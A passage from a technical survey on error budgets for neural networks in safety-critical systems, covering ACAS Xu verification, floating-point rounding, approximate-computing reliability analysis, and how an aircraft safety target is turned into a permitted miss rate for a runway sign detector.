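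They then worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For each small group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which proved the group unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a normal starting point to a collision.

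A path to a collision in the modified system might result from the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found collisions in the original system too. These collisions occurred even with accurate sensors and the other aircraft flying straight. A real system has to work in those conditions too, so less favourable assumptions would not make the design safe. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. The collisions were found in an early prototype of ACAS Xu and do not show that later versions are unsafe.

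A proof about a component is useful for an error budget only if the proved property is strong enough to support the system's requirement. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe sensible behaviour, but together they do not imply that aircraft stay apart, and a faster verifier would not have changed that.

### Deriving the network's property from a system proof

Engineers can instead start with the system's requirement and work out what the network has to satisfy. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, build on a method of this kind called VerSAILLE. They illustrate it with a robot at a distance p from a wall. The robot chooses a speed v towards the wall and keeps it for up to T seconds. It cannot hit the wall during that time if:

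T × v ≤ p

If the robot follows this rule in every cycle, it ends each one without having crossed the wall, so by induction it never hits the wall. Engineers prove this part in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, without reference to any network. They then use a network verifier to check that T × f(p) ≤ p for every distance p in the permitted range. This check covers only a single decision, but combined with the induction proof it gives a guarantee with no time limit, whereas most reachability tools cover a fixed period.

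A related approach uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep falling as the system settles. The drone questions in VNN-COMP are of this type. Fink and colleagues note that such functions remain difficult to find for large networks.

Someone also has to connect the two proofs correctly. A proof about a car may use metres and seconds, while the network's inputs are scaled numbers with no units. Vehicle, a specification language, addresses this mismatch by letting an engineer write the property once, in the terms of the problem. Its compiler then translates the property into queries for a network verifier. Once the verifier has confirmed the property, the engineer can use it in a proof assistant to help prove a result about the whole program.

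Without such a tool, engineers often add the surrounding equations to the network as extra layers. Ladner and colleagues describe benchmarks that include a control system's dynamics or a power grid's constraints in this way.

### When the computer rounds the numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers and ignore rounding. In real arithmetic, the first example network returns exactly 1 for every x ≥ 0. In 32-bit floating point, when x is 16,777,216, x + 1 rounds back to x, so the network returns 0.

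Such extreme inputs are easy to exclude, but even small errors matter when a property holds with no margin. For inputs between 0 and 1, rounding can make the same network return slightly less than 1, which would violate the proved property f(x) ≥ 1. Teuber and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that rounding errors can accumulate and lead to incorrect or unsafe decisions.

The VNN-COMP organisers met a related problem when checking counterexamples. An input very close to the boundary may violate a property on one software platform and satisfy it on another. In 2026 they gave full points to counterexamples that missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001, but did not let these counterexamples overturn another tool's proof. This rule makes the scoring consistent but does not show which answer is right for an aircraft's computer.

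Teuber and colleagues allocate part of the error budget to rounding. They describe control as a game in which Demon chooses the control action and Angel then changes it by up to a fixed amount δ. A rule is robust if Demon always has a permitted action that remains safe whatever Angel does.

The robot's rule fails this test if the robot can only move forwards. At the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and the slightest positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still push the robot up to the wall over several cycles. The rule becomes robust if the robot can also reverse. Engineers can then ask the verifier to prove a stronger property:

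T × (f(p) + ε) ≤ p, for every error ε between −δ and δ

Finally, the tool Daisy generates code whose rounding error stays below δ. For the robot, Teuber and colleagues proved that errors of up to 0.25 were safe. A standard 32-bit version of the code had an error of about 0.000005 and took 68 processor cycles. By allowing more rounding error within that limit, Daisy produced a version that used at most 17 bits and took 30 cycles.

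They also tested the method on cruise control and on two of the VerticalCAS networks:

| Controller | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| VerticalCAS, "do not climb" | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
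| VerticalCAS, "do not descend" | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The continuous cruise controller already had a safety proof in real arithmetic, but its rule was not robust because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the rule before they could verify the network with errors included.

The other three controllers choose between fixed actions, so a tiny error can switch the choice, as with the braking decision at 30 metres. The proof allows the choice to change, provided every action that could result from an error is safe. The two VerticalCAS networks passed, although earlier work had shown that the full set of VerticalCAS networks is unsafe.

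### Which networks have a suitable specification?

One objection is that these proofs work only when someone can describe the inputs and the correct behaviour with a few numbers. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and the VerticalCAS networks three. A camera image has thousands or millions, and no formula specifies which images contain a runway. Estornell and colleagues point out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so a limit on how far each pixel may change would have to be too loose to be useful if it covered such a turn. Fink and colleagues add that most general tools for analysing control loops don't scale to networks with many parameters.

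However, many useful networks have few inputs and a clear specification. Controllers often receive only a few measurements, such as distances and speeds, and must keep a physical quantity within limits. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, researchers have verified properties of a network that controls a cooling tower. Networks that replace tables are also good candidates, because the original table supplies a correct answer for each entry. Engineers can prove how far the network departs from the table, although they still need a separate argument that following the table is safe.

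This reply is convincing for the controller itself, but the controller relies on measurements that may contain errors. Teuber and colleagues' method can allow for these errors if someone supplies a bound on them. If a radar measures the distance, its specification may provide that bound. If another network estimates the distance from a camera image, engineers need a bound on that network's error before the controller's proof applies to the whole system.

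## Failure rates: reliability accounting from approximate computing

An engineer who cannot bound the size of a network's errors may still be able to measure how often those errors are unacceptable. Researchers in approximate computing have worked out how to budget with such rates. They let some calculations go wrong to save time or energy, and track how the errors affect the program's output.

Their case is strongest where an occasional error does little harm. A video encoder, for example, searches an earlier frame for the block of pixels most similar to the current one, so that it can describe the current block in terms of the earlier one. If it picks the second-best block, the video still plays, but the file may be larger or the picture slightly worse. Preventing every such error would use time and energy for little benefit. A worst-case bound doesn't help much, because one flipped bit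 can turn a number into a wildly different one. The bound is the same whether this happens every second or once a century, while a failure rate distinguishes the two.

### Replacing a function with a network

In *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs*, Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues (2012) replaced one function in each of six ordinary programs with a small neural network. The programmer marks a function that runs often and can tolerate imprecise results. The compiler then runs the program on sample data, records the function's inputs and outputs, and trains a network to imitate it. When the finished program runs, a specialized processor runs the network in place of the original code.

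One of the programs finds edges in images. Its marked function takes nine neighbouring pixels and estimates how sharply the brightness changes. It runs once per pixel, so a single training image of 512 by 512 pixels supplies 262,144 examples. The code that computes each pixel's memory address stays exact, because an error there could make the program read the wrong memory. The programmer is responsible for choosing which code can be approximated and for ensuring that imprecise results cannot cause a catastrophic failure.

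| Program | Error in the final output | Speed compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | 7.22% | 3.6 times |
| Joint angles for a robot arm | 7.50% | 11.1 times |
| Triangle intersection for 3D games | 7.32% | 1.7 times |
| JPEG compression | 9.56% | 1.6 times |
| K-means clustering | 6.18% | 0.76 times |
| Edge detection | 3.44% | 1.9 times |

In simulations of the processor, the programs ran 2.3 times as fast on average and used a third of the energy. Without the special hardware, all six ran slower than the originals, by factors of 4.5 to 74. The review *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) lists a later study that replaced regions of code with networks and made applications 1.89 to 16.8 times as fast.

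The errors in the table are averages over test inputs. In each program, at least 80 percent of the output elements, such as pixels, had errors below 10 percent, but nothing limited the errors in the rest.

### Working backwards through the code

Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard (2013), in *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware*, describe a programming language, Rely, that can guarantee a failure rate. They designed it for energy-saving chips that occasionally return a wrong result. For the video encoder's block search, the programmer writes this requirement:

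reliability of the result ≥ 0.99 × R(pblocks, cblock)

Here pblocks holds the candidate blocks from the earlier frame, and cblock is the current block. Their joint reliability, R, is the probability that both are correct when the search starts. If R is 1, the search must return the correct block at least 99 percent of the time, and if R is 0.98, at least 97.02 percent of the time. Because R covers both inputs together, the programmer doesn't have to assume that their errors are independent.

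Rely's analysis starts at the end of the function and works backwards:

1. The last statement reads the answer from unreliable memory. Each read fails with probability 10⁻⁷, so the result's reliability is at least (1 − 10⁻⁷) times the reliability of the stored answer.
2. At each earlier calculation, the analysis replaces a variable with the variables that produced it and multiplies by the reliability of the operations involved.
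3. At an if-statement, it also includes the reliability of the comparison, since a fault there could send the program down the wrong branch. It then keeps the least reliable path.
4. For a loop with a fixed number of passes, it repeats this for every pass.

The search compares 20 candidate blocks, with 2,564 unreliable operations for each. The reliability of the whole search is therefore about:

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^(20 × 2,564) ≈ 0.994885

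The remaining conditions are that 0.99 ≤ 0.994885 and that the result depends on no inputs other than the two named in the requirement. Both hold, so the search meets its requirement for any value of R.

The analysis counts a run as correct only if no operation fails. This is pessimistic, because some faults leave the answer unchanged, but it means Carbin and colleagues don't need to know which videos people will encode or what a faulty operation returns.

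Long-running loops are also a problem. If a loop has no fixed limit on its number of iterations, Rely assigns a reliability of zero to any variable that the loop updates with unreliable operations. In the taxiway example, each step removes 40 percent of the old deviation, so the aircraft can stay near the centreline indefinitely. Rely would still give its position a reliability of zero, because it treats any departure from the exact value as a failure.

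### Why independence hardly matters in series

Multiplying reliabilities assumes that faults occur independently. Suppose a system has three parts in series, so that it needs all three to be right, and each is right 99 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the system is right with probability:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970299, or 97.03 percent

Without that assumption, engineers can use the union bound: the probability that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. The system is therefore right with probability at least:

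1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97, or 97 percent

Dropping the independence assumption lowers the guaranteed reliability by 0.03 percentage points, to 97 percent, the figure when no two parts ever fail on the same input. If haze made all three parts fail together, the system would be right 99 percent of the time, so shared causes of failure make a series system more reliable. Independence matters greatly for redundant parts, where the system fails only if all of them do. For the block search, the union bound gives 0.994872, almost the same as Rely's figure.

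The two methods give very different results when the failure probabilities have a large sum. For 100 parts that are each right 99 percent of the time, the probability that all are right is 36.6 percent if failures are independent, while the union bound gives only a lower limit of zero. The rates for the separate parts must also apply to the same mix of inputs.

### Deciding where to allow errors

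With Rely, the programmer decides which operations may be unreliable. Misailovic, Carbin and colleagues (2014), in *Chisel*, automated this choice. Their system gives each operation k a variable θₖ, which is 1 if the operation runs on the unreliable hardware and 0 if it runs exactly. If rₖ is the operation's reliability on the unreliable hardware, the reliability of the whole calculation is a product of terms rₖ^θₖ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

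θ₁ log r₁ + θ₂ log r₂ + … ≥ log(required reliability)

When failures are rare, −log r is almost equal to the failure probability, so the constraint roughly requires the failure probabilities of the chosen operations to add up to no more than a permitted total, which is an error budget. Because the constraint is linear, a standard optimisation program can find the choice that saves the most energy.

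Chisel also accepts requirements that combine the size and frequency of errors. The programmer can ask for a result within a distance d of the exact answer with probability r, given limits on the errors in the inputs. Setting r to 1 gives a worst-case bound, and setting d to 0 gives a Rely requirement. A requirement that a distance estimate be within 1 metre of the exact answer 99 percent of the time lies between the two.

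To choose r for a program that enlarges images, Misailovic and colleagues replaced some of the calculated pixels with random colours. The images were unacceptable when 80 percent of the pixels were right and acceptable at 99 percent or more, so they set r to 99.5 percent. This guarantees an expected signal-to-noise ratio of at least 23 decibels for every image, because even if each wrong pixel is as wrong as it can be, the average squared error is at most 0.5 percent of its maximum. Typical images had a ratio of about 31 decibels. The calculated energy saving was 19.35 percent for this program and between 8.7 and 19.8 percent across five programs.

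### A guarantee from sample inputs

Rely and Chisel take failure probabilities from a hardware specification. A network has no such specification, so someone has to measure its errors. *Towards Statistical Guarantees in Controlling Quality Tradeoffs for Approximate Acceleration* (Mahajan, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2016) reports such measurements for networks like those of Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues. No more than a fifth of a program's output elements had large errors, so the paper's system, MITHRA, tries to identify the calls responsible and sends those calls to the original function.

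MITHRA first sets a threshold for the error in a single call:

1. Choose a trial threshold.
2. Run the program on 250 sets of sample inputs, such as 250 images, calculating both the network's answer and the exact one. Use the exact answer wherever the network's error exceeds the threshold.
3. Count how many of the 250 final outputs meet the quality target, for example a loss of at most 5 percent.
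4. From that count, calculate a lower limit on the share of future input sets that will meet the target, with 95 percent confidence.
5. Tighten the threshold if the share is too low, loosen it if there is room to spare, and repeat.

In normal use, calculating the exact answer every time would cancel the time the network saves. A small classifier therefore predicts, from the inputs alone, whether the network's error will exceed the threshold. If the classifier predicts that it will, the processor runs the original function.

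Mahajan and colleagues tested the result on 250 new input sets, and 235 met the 5 percent target. This gives 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of similar input sets will meet the target. The programs ran 2.5 times as fast as the originals on average. A perfect classifier would have made them another 26 percent faster.

The guarantee allows one output in ten to miss the target by any amount. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for compressed photographs, but a flight controller would need a much stronger one. The guarantee also covers only input sets that resemble the samples.

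### What changes when a network makes the errors

The union bound holds for any kind of failure, so engineers can add a network's failure rate to those of other parts. Two other features of the hardware case do not apply to networks.

The first is the benefit of retrying. If a stray particle corrupts an addition and a checker detects the error, the computer can repeat the calculation. If each attempt has an independent 10⁻⁷ chance of a fault, the chance of two faults in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. A trained network is deterministic, so a retry would repeat the error, and MITHRA has to call different code instead. But as Mahajan and colleagues point out, this repeatability is also why a classifier may be able to predict the error from the input.

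The other difference is that a hardware fault rate applies to every input. Each search has at least a 99 percent chance of being right, whichever blocks the encoder compares. A network's failure rate, like the sign detector's, depends on which inputs it receives. If the network fails on hazy pictures, its failures will also come in long runs.

Published error rates also vary between tests. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured errors of 3.44 percent for edge detection and 7.32 percent for triangle intersection. Mahajan and colleagues measured 9.96 and 17.69 percent with networks of the same size and layout. The cause is unclear because the test inputs differed and the training may have too. An engineer who had based an error budget on the earlier figures would have far exceeded it in the later tests.

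### Neural surrogates of programs

Researchers now call a network that imitates a program a neural surrogate. In *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021) trained one to imitate a 10,000-line simulator that predicts how long a processor takes to run a piece of code. The surrogate ran 1.6 times as fast as the simulator on the same ordinary hardware. They required its average difference from the simulator to be at most 10 percent and achieved 9.1 percent.

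An average of this kind is a weak specification, because a surrogate that was exact on 90 percent of its inputs and wrong by 100 percent on the rest would also satisfy it. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to guarantee that the training inputs resemble the ones users will supply.

Compared with measurements on a real processor, the simulator had an average error of 25.0 percent and the surrogate had an average error of 27.1 percent. Replacing the simulator with the surrogate added only 2.1 percentage points of error because, where the two differed, the surrogate was sometimes closer to the measurements.

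One response to changing inputs is to train a separate network for each path through the original program. *Turaco* (Renda, Ding and Carbin, 2023) illustrates this with a program that calculates the brightness of a point from the height of the sun, following different paths at night, at twilight and by day. The original program's exact conditions select which network to use, so no network has to approximate a jump between paths.

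The method then divides the training examples according to how often each path occurs and how hard it is to learn:

| Path | Share of inputs | Examples needed for equal accuracy, relative to night | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 50% | 1 | 36.9% |
| Twilight | 10% | 1.4 | 14.0% |
| Day | 40% | 3.7 | 49.1% |

This allocation minimises an upper bound on the expected error. Across a range of real programs, it reduced the error by about 5 percent compared with simpler sampling methods, but individual results ranged from a 30 percent reduction to a 500 percent increase.

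With separate error figures for each path, engineers could also recalculate the overall average when conditions change. Suppose the average errors are 1 percent at night, 2 percent at twilight and 4 percent by day. With the shares in the table, the overall average is 2.3 percent. If the program runs only by day, the average rises to 4 percent. This works if the inputs within each path stay similar, but a new kind of daytime scene could raise the 4 percent figure.

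A surrogate inside a closed loop can create its own unfamiliar inputs. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used networks to replace part of a simulation of a collapsing star, where each step's output becomes the next step's input. They compared 14 networks and found that, within families of similar networks, test error barely correlated with how long the simulation ran before crashing.

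They also added a gate that sent unfamiliar inputs to the exact solver, much as MITHRA does with difficult calls. MITHRA saves time because the network can handle most calls. In the star simulation, the loop moved so far from the training data that the gate sent 96.8 to 99.7 percent of the inputs to the solver, and the program ran slightly slower than the original.

Even a gated run that never crashed had a density error of −19.9 percent after 6,000 steps. The error grew steadily in one direction, by about 0.003 percentage points per step. A crash count would have recorded no failures, and a per-step error threshold would have had to be extremely tight to catch the drift. These results come from one simulation code, but error can accumulate this way in any loop that doesn't correct a steady bias.

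Some researchers are instead trying to judge each answer as it arrives. *NeuroForge* (2026) describes a network for fluid flow that is meant to pass uncertain regions to a conventional solver, but the current release only reports which regions it would pass. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) develops certificates for individual results from physics simulations, including results from networks. A valid certificate for one result does not depend on how often the network is wrong elsewhere.

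## Deriving a network's permitted error rate from an aircraft safety target

In approximate computing, programmers choose a failure rate by deciding how much error users will tolerate, such as how many wrong pixels an image can contain and still be acceptable. Aircraft engineers have to start from the harm a failure could cause and derive the network's permitted error rate from that. Pai does this for a system that warns taxiing pilots about "No Entry" signs, adapting an example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The network looks for a sign in each camera picture, and confirmation logic counts the detections in each group of twelve pictures. If a group has enough detections, a controller alerts the crew through the aircraft's warning system.

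The network has time for only about twelve pictures, at about ten a second, to find a sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 15.4 metres per second, so it travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds allowed for the pilot to react, then another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. If the aircraft could brake only half as hard, reacting and stopping would take 86 metres and leave no time for detection.

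### From flight hours to signs

Pai's example classes a failure of the alert as minor, because pilots still look out for signs themselves and the alert is an extra protection in case they are distracted. FAA guidance allows minor failures at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree then allocates part of this to missed signs:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Minor failure of the alert | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
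| Share for missed signs | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| Two signs per flight on average | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign |

The example assumes a four-hour flight, so a rate of 10⁻³ per hour is about 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. The budget for missed signs is therefore a tenth of the total, leaving the rest for hardware faults and other causes.

Pai describes the final figure as a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if the figure is a limit per sign. With two signs per flight and a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ each, the union bound puts the probability of missing at least one sign at no more than 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, whether or not the misses are independent. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ were the limit for the whole flight, the limit for each sign would be only 10⁻⁴.

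Pai keeps these numbers but corrects the fault tree. The original treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can also be missing because the network failed to recognise the sign, even though all the equipment was working, so Pai treats this as a malfunction.

### From signs to pictures

The confirmation logic requires at least 6 detections in 12 pictures, in any order. It therefore misses a sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability p, and the misses are independent, then:

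probability of missing the sign = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k pictures are misses. Setting the result to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives p of about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a target of 0.1, so the network has to find the sign in at least 90 percent of pictures. At p = 0.1, the system would miss about 0.5 signs in 10,000, a quarter of the allowed 2 in 10,000.

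The limit on p depends strongly on the confirmation threshold. By the same formula, requiring 5 detections would raise it to about 0.17, and requiring 7 would lower it to about 0.08. A lower threshold also makes false alarms more likely. The 2024 assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues used a threshold of 5 and allowed p to reach 0.19, based on a different probability distribution that Pai considers poorly justified. Pai's formula gives a miss rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the target.

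Pai also sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187, the largest share of misses allowed in a group of twelve pictures. With p = 0.1, the average number of misses is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.04, and (1.2 + 1.04)/12 is about 0.187. This allows two misses per group. But a network with p = 0.1 and independent misses would have three or more in about 11 percent of groups, and the confirmation logic tolerates six. The ratio therefore works better as a warning sign than as a strict limit on every group.

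### When misses occur together

To see how much depends on independence, suppose the network misses the sign in 12 percent of pictures. The confirmation rule is still 6 out of 12.

| How the misses occur | Signs missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0.8 times |
| In every picture for 1 percent of signs, independently for the rest | 1 in 100 | 50 times |
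| Always together | 12 in 100 | 600 times |

The network's error rate per picture is the same in all three rows. In the last row, taking twelve pictures is no better than taking one. The middle row could describe a network that works well except when the sun is directly behind the sign.

Twelve pictures taken within 1.2 seconds share the same light, weather and dirt on the lens, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, but how strongly they are correlated has to be measured. Assuming independence also makes the per-picture target insensitive to the safety target. With a safety target a thousand times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per sign, the network could still miss the sign in about 4.4 percent of pictures under the formula.

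Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent, but says the independence assumption is used only to set the requirements. Engineers must then test the component against those requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, on realistic, correlated pictures. This defence is reasonable as long as they test that limit directly.

Pai also argues, less convincingly, that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements based on random errors are the minimum needed, and any network that meets them will also meet the safety target. The table shows that meeting the per-picture requirement alone doesn't guarantee this, because a network could miss only 10 percent of pictures and still miss 10 percent of signs.

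### How much testing the target requires

The per-picture target applies to the network's failure probability in the conditions it will meet in use, which machine-learning researchers call its generalisation error. Engineers can't measure this exactly, so they estimate it from test pictures that played no part in training. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many they need:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

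Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true error rates, and δ is an upper limit on the probability of a larger gap. The target for the measured rate is 0.1, and the true rate must not exceed 0.124. Pai sets ε to half the difference, 0.012, and δ to 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 26,393 pictures. It makes no assumption about the error rate, so it is pessimistic. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which gives about 6,800 pictures for an error rate near 10 percent.

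Both figures are counts of independent samples, so twelve pictures of the same sign don't count as twelve samples. Engineers could use one picture from each approach to a sign, but this wouldn't show whether misses within an approach occur together.

A more direct test would run the whole component on complete approaches and count the signs it misses. If it missed none in about 15,000 independent approaches (7,500 flights at two signs per flight), engineers could be 95 percent confident that its miss rate was below 2 × 10⁻⁴. They would need about 34,500 approaches for 99.9 percent confidence. This test takes more data than the per-picture one, but its validity doesn't depend on how the misses are distributed within an approach.

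The test data also have to match the conditions of use. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) specifies test images from three airports, in four types of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, so 26,393 images would provide only about 20 each. One of the paper's networks had an average precision of 100 percent on test images from a flight simulator, but the specification covers signs 10 to 16 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs 20 metres just to brake, so this result is little evidence for a system that has to detect signs from 85 metres.

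An average over all conditions can also hide a failure in one of them. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on the runway. After training on images from all conditions, the network had a mean squared error of 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies, but 15.7 at night. The test set had 26,396 images, almost exactly Pai's number, but only 6,652 were night-time images. For a network whose answers are either right or wrong, 6,652 images would give an ε of 0.024 for night-time performance, twice what Pai allows.

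Engineers may therefore need enough data for each condition separately. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes this point for car detectors that use laser scanners. For these detectors, the minimum amount of data per condition depends on the number of independent frames or recorded sequences. The paper proposes a statistical test of whether a target met in one condition, such as clear weather, is also met in another.

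### Why theoretical bounds are usually too loose

A generalisation bound is a limit on a network's error rate on new inputs, usually one that holds with a stated probability. Pai's calculation gives a simple bound based on test data. Researchers have also tried to derive bounds from the training data, which would avoid the need for separate test data.

The difficulty is that training chooses the network to fit those data. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, so there are N = 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. Some of them would fit the training data well by luck, and training might select one of these. The simplest bound covers this possibility by applying Hoeffding's inequality to every possible network and adding up the probabilities:

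gap between training error and true error ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

With 26,393 training images and δ = 0.001, the limit on the gap is 205 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. Reducing the limit to 1.2 points would take about 770 million images. With test images, the network is fixed before it is run on them, so N is 1 and the size of the network doesn't matter. Pai suggests that the formula for test images could also determine the size of the training set, but for the same reason this doesn't work without a correction for N.

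Modern bounds are much tighter than this simple one. Many use the PAC-Bayes framework, which roughly replaces the count of all possible networks with a measure of how far training moved from an initial guess. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) reports that such methods give meaningful bounds for fairly small image classifiers trained on enough data, and even for some language models. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that these bounds can be about as tight as those from test data.

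A meaningful limit on a network's error rate may still be far above what an aircraft allows. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* counts a limit as meaningful if it rules anything out, so a guarantee that the error rate is below 60 percent would qualify. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) finds that in practice these limits are too loose to predict much about a network's behaviour, and tries to tighten them by verifying whole regions of inputs. *MLEAP*, a research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so they can favour a network that generalises worse.

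Some of these bounds also apply only to a compressed or randomly perturbed version of the network, but engineers need a figure for the one they will install. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) addresses this problem. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) also certifies the deployed network, but relies on errors on held-out data. For now, a large, representative test set remains the more practical source of evidence for a target like Pai's.

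### Obstacle detection on freight trains

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tied a network's error rate to a safety target for freight trains with no staff on board. The paper's design uses conventional, verifiable software for almost everything except obstacle detection.

They analyse the trained network's layers and divide the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them. They use these classes in statistical tests that estimate the probability of a dangerous error, with an upper confidence limit. The tests are meant to exercise the whole network, including parts that a random sample of images might rarely use. If the estimated error is too high, developers train the network further.

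A probabilistic model then combines the error rates of several detectors. Peleska and colleagues use three modules, each with two channels, and the train proceeds normally only if all three modules agree. They calculate that this design has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour even if all the sensors are cameras, which is within the limit for the assurance level they assume. They restrict this result to trains running at up to 120 kilometres per hour because they found no reliable published failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

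This figure relies on independence between detectors, much as Pai's formula relies on independence between pictures. If three modules each missed one obstacle in 1,000 independently, all three would miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. But if fog obscured the view of all three cameras, every module could report a clear track. The train does have a safe response when the modules' outputs differ. It can slow down or stop, although this causes some delay.

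### Combining prior confidence with test results

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to use whatever engineers know about a network before the final tests begin. Like Pai, they treat generalisation error as a probability of failure. They start with the confidence engineers have gained from development and formal verification, then update it as the network operates without failing.

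Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and choosing one for convenience can make the result too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as being 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴. The method then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement.

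To apply this to Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, the least favourable case puts the 90 percent at exactly 10⁻⁴ and the other 10 percent just above 2 × 10⁻⁴. After n approaches without a missed sign, confidence that the component meets the limit is approximately:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−0.0001n))

This reaches 95 percent confidence after about 7,500 approaches, half as many as testing alone would need. Starting from 50 percent confidence would take about 29,400 approaches, so a weak prior does not help under such cautious assumptions.

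The result depends on whether engineers can justify the initial 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that formal verification could help, for example by proving that the network's answer stays the same within small regions around known inputs. If these regions covered all but a small share of the inputs expected in use, that share would limit the failure rate. The assessor would still have to judge whether the verification tool was correct and whether every input in a region had the same correct answer. Zhao and colleagues describe how to quantify other development work as an open problem. Their method also assumes independent demands and unchanging operating conditions.

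In 2020, Zhao and colleagues hoped that developers could gain some confidence that a network had no avoidable errors. Two of them, Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, were less optimistic in a 2023 paper with Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. The paper describes a perfect network as unlikely for any real application because failures are too easy to find. It proposes statistical guarantees that engineers can extend from the network to the whole system.

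### The case for a target based on harm

Even with its weaknesses, Pai's derivation gives developers a reason for choosing one error rate over another. Machine-learning projects often set error rates without deriving them from a safety target. The *MLEAP* project, for example, aimed for a word error rate of 10 percent in transcribing air traffic control instructions, a measure that gives a wrong altitude the same weight as a wrong greeting. Pai's fault tree sets a limit on how often the network may miss a sign, which is the error that matters. If that limit is too hard to meet, engineers can see which other parts of the design they might change, such as the camera's range or the confirmation rule.

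The method also extends to networks that estimate quantities instead of recognising objects. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, proposes measuring how often such a network's error exceeds a safety threshold. The thesis lists converting that frequency into a probability of failure per flight hour as future work.

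Pai acknowledges that the example assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other objects that the network could mistake for a "No Entry" sign. The example sets no separate allowance for unusual or distorted pictures, and the network's error rate could drift if operating conditions changed. It also doesn't yet limit false alarms or confusion between signs, so Pai says the current requirements are more optimistic than they should be. Adding those limits could rule out some of the lower confirmation thresholds, and a higher threshold would reduce the network's allowance for missed signs.

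## Checking each answer and correcting it

Pai's network needs a permitted error rate because no later code can check whether "no sign here" is correct. In some systems, exact code can check or correct every answer before anything else uses it. Mistakes by the learned component then make the system slower or increase its memory use, but the final answers are still correct. The best-developed examples come from databases.

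### Learned indexes

Databases often store records in order of a key, such as a timestamp. Binary search finds a key by looking at the middle record, discarding the half that can't contain the key, and repeating. With 100 million records, this takes about 27 comparisons. Most databases instead use a B-tree, a hierarchy of selected keys that narrows the search in larger steps.

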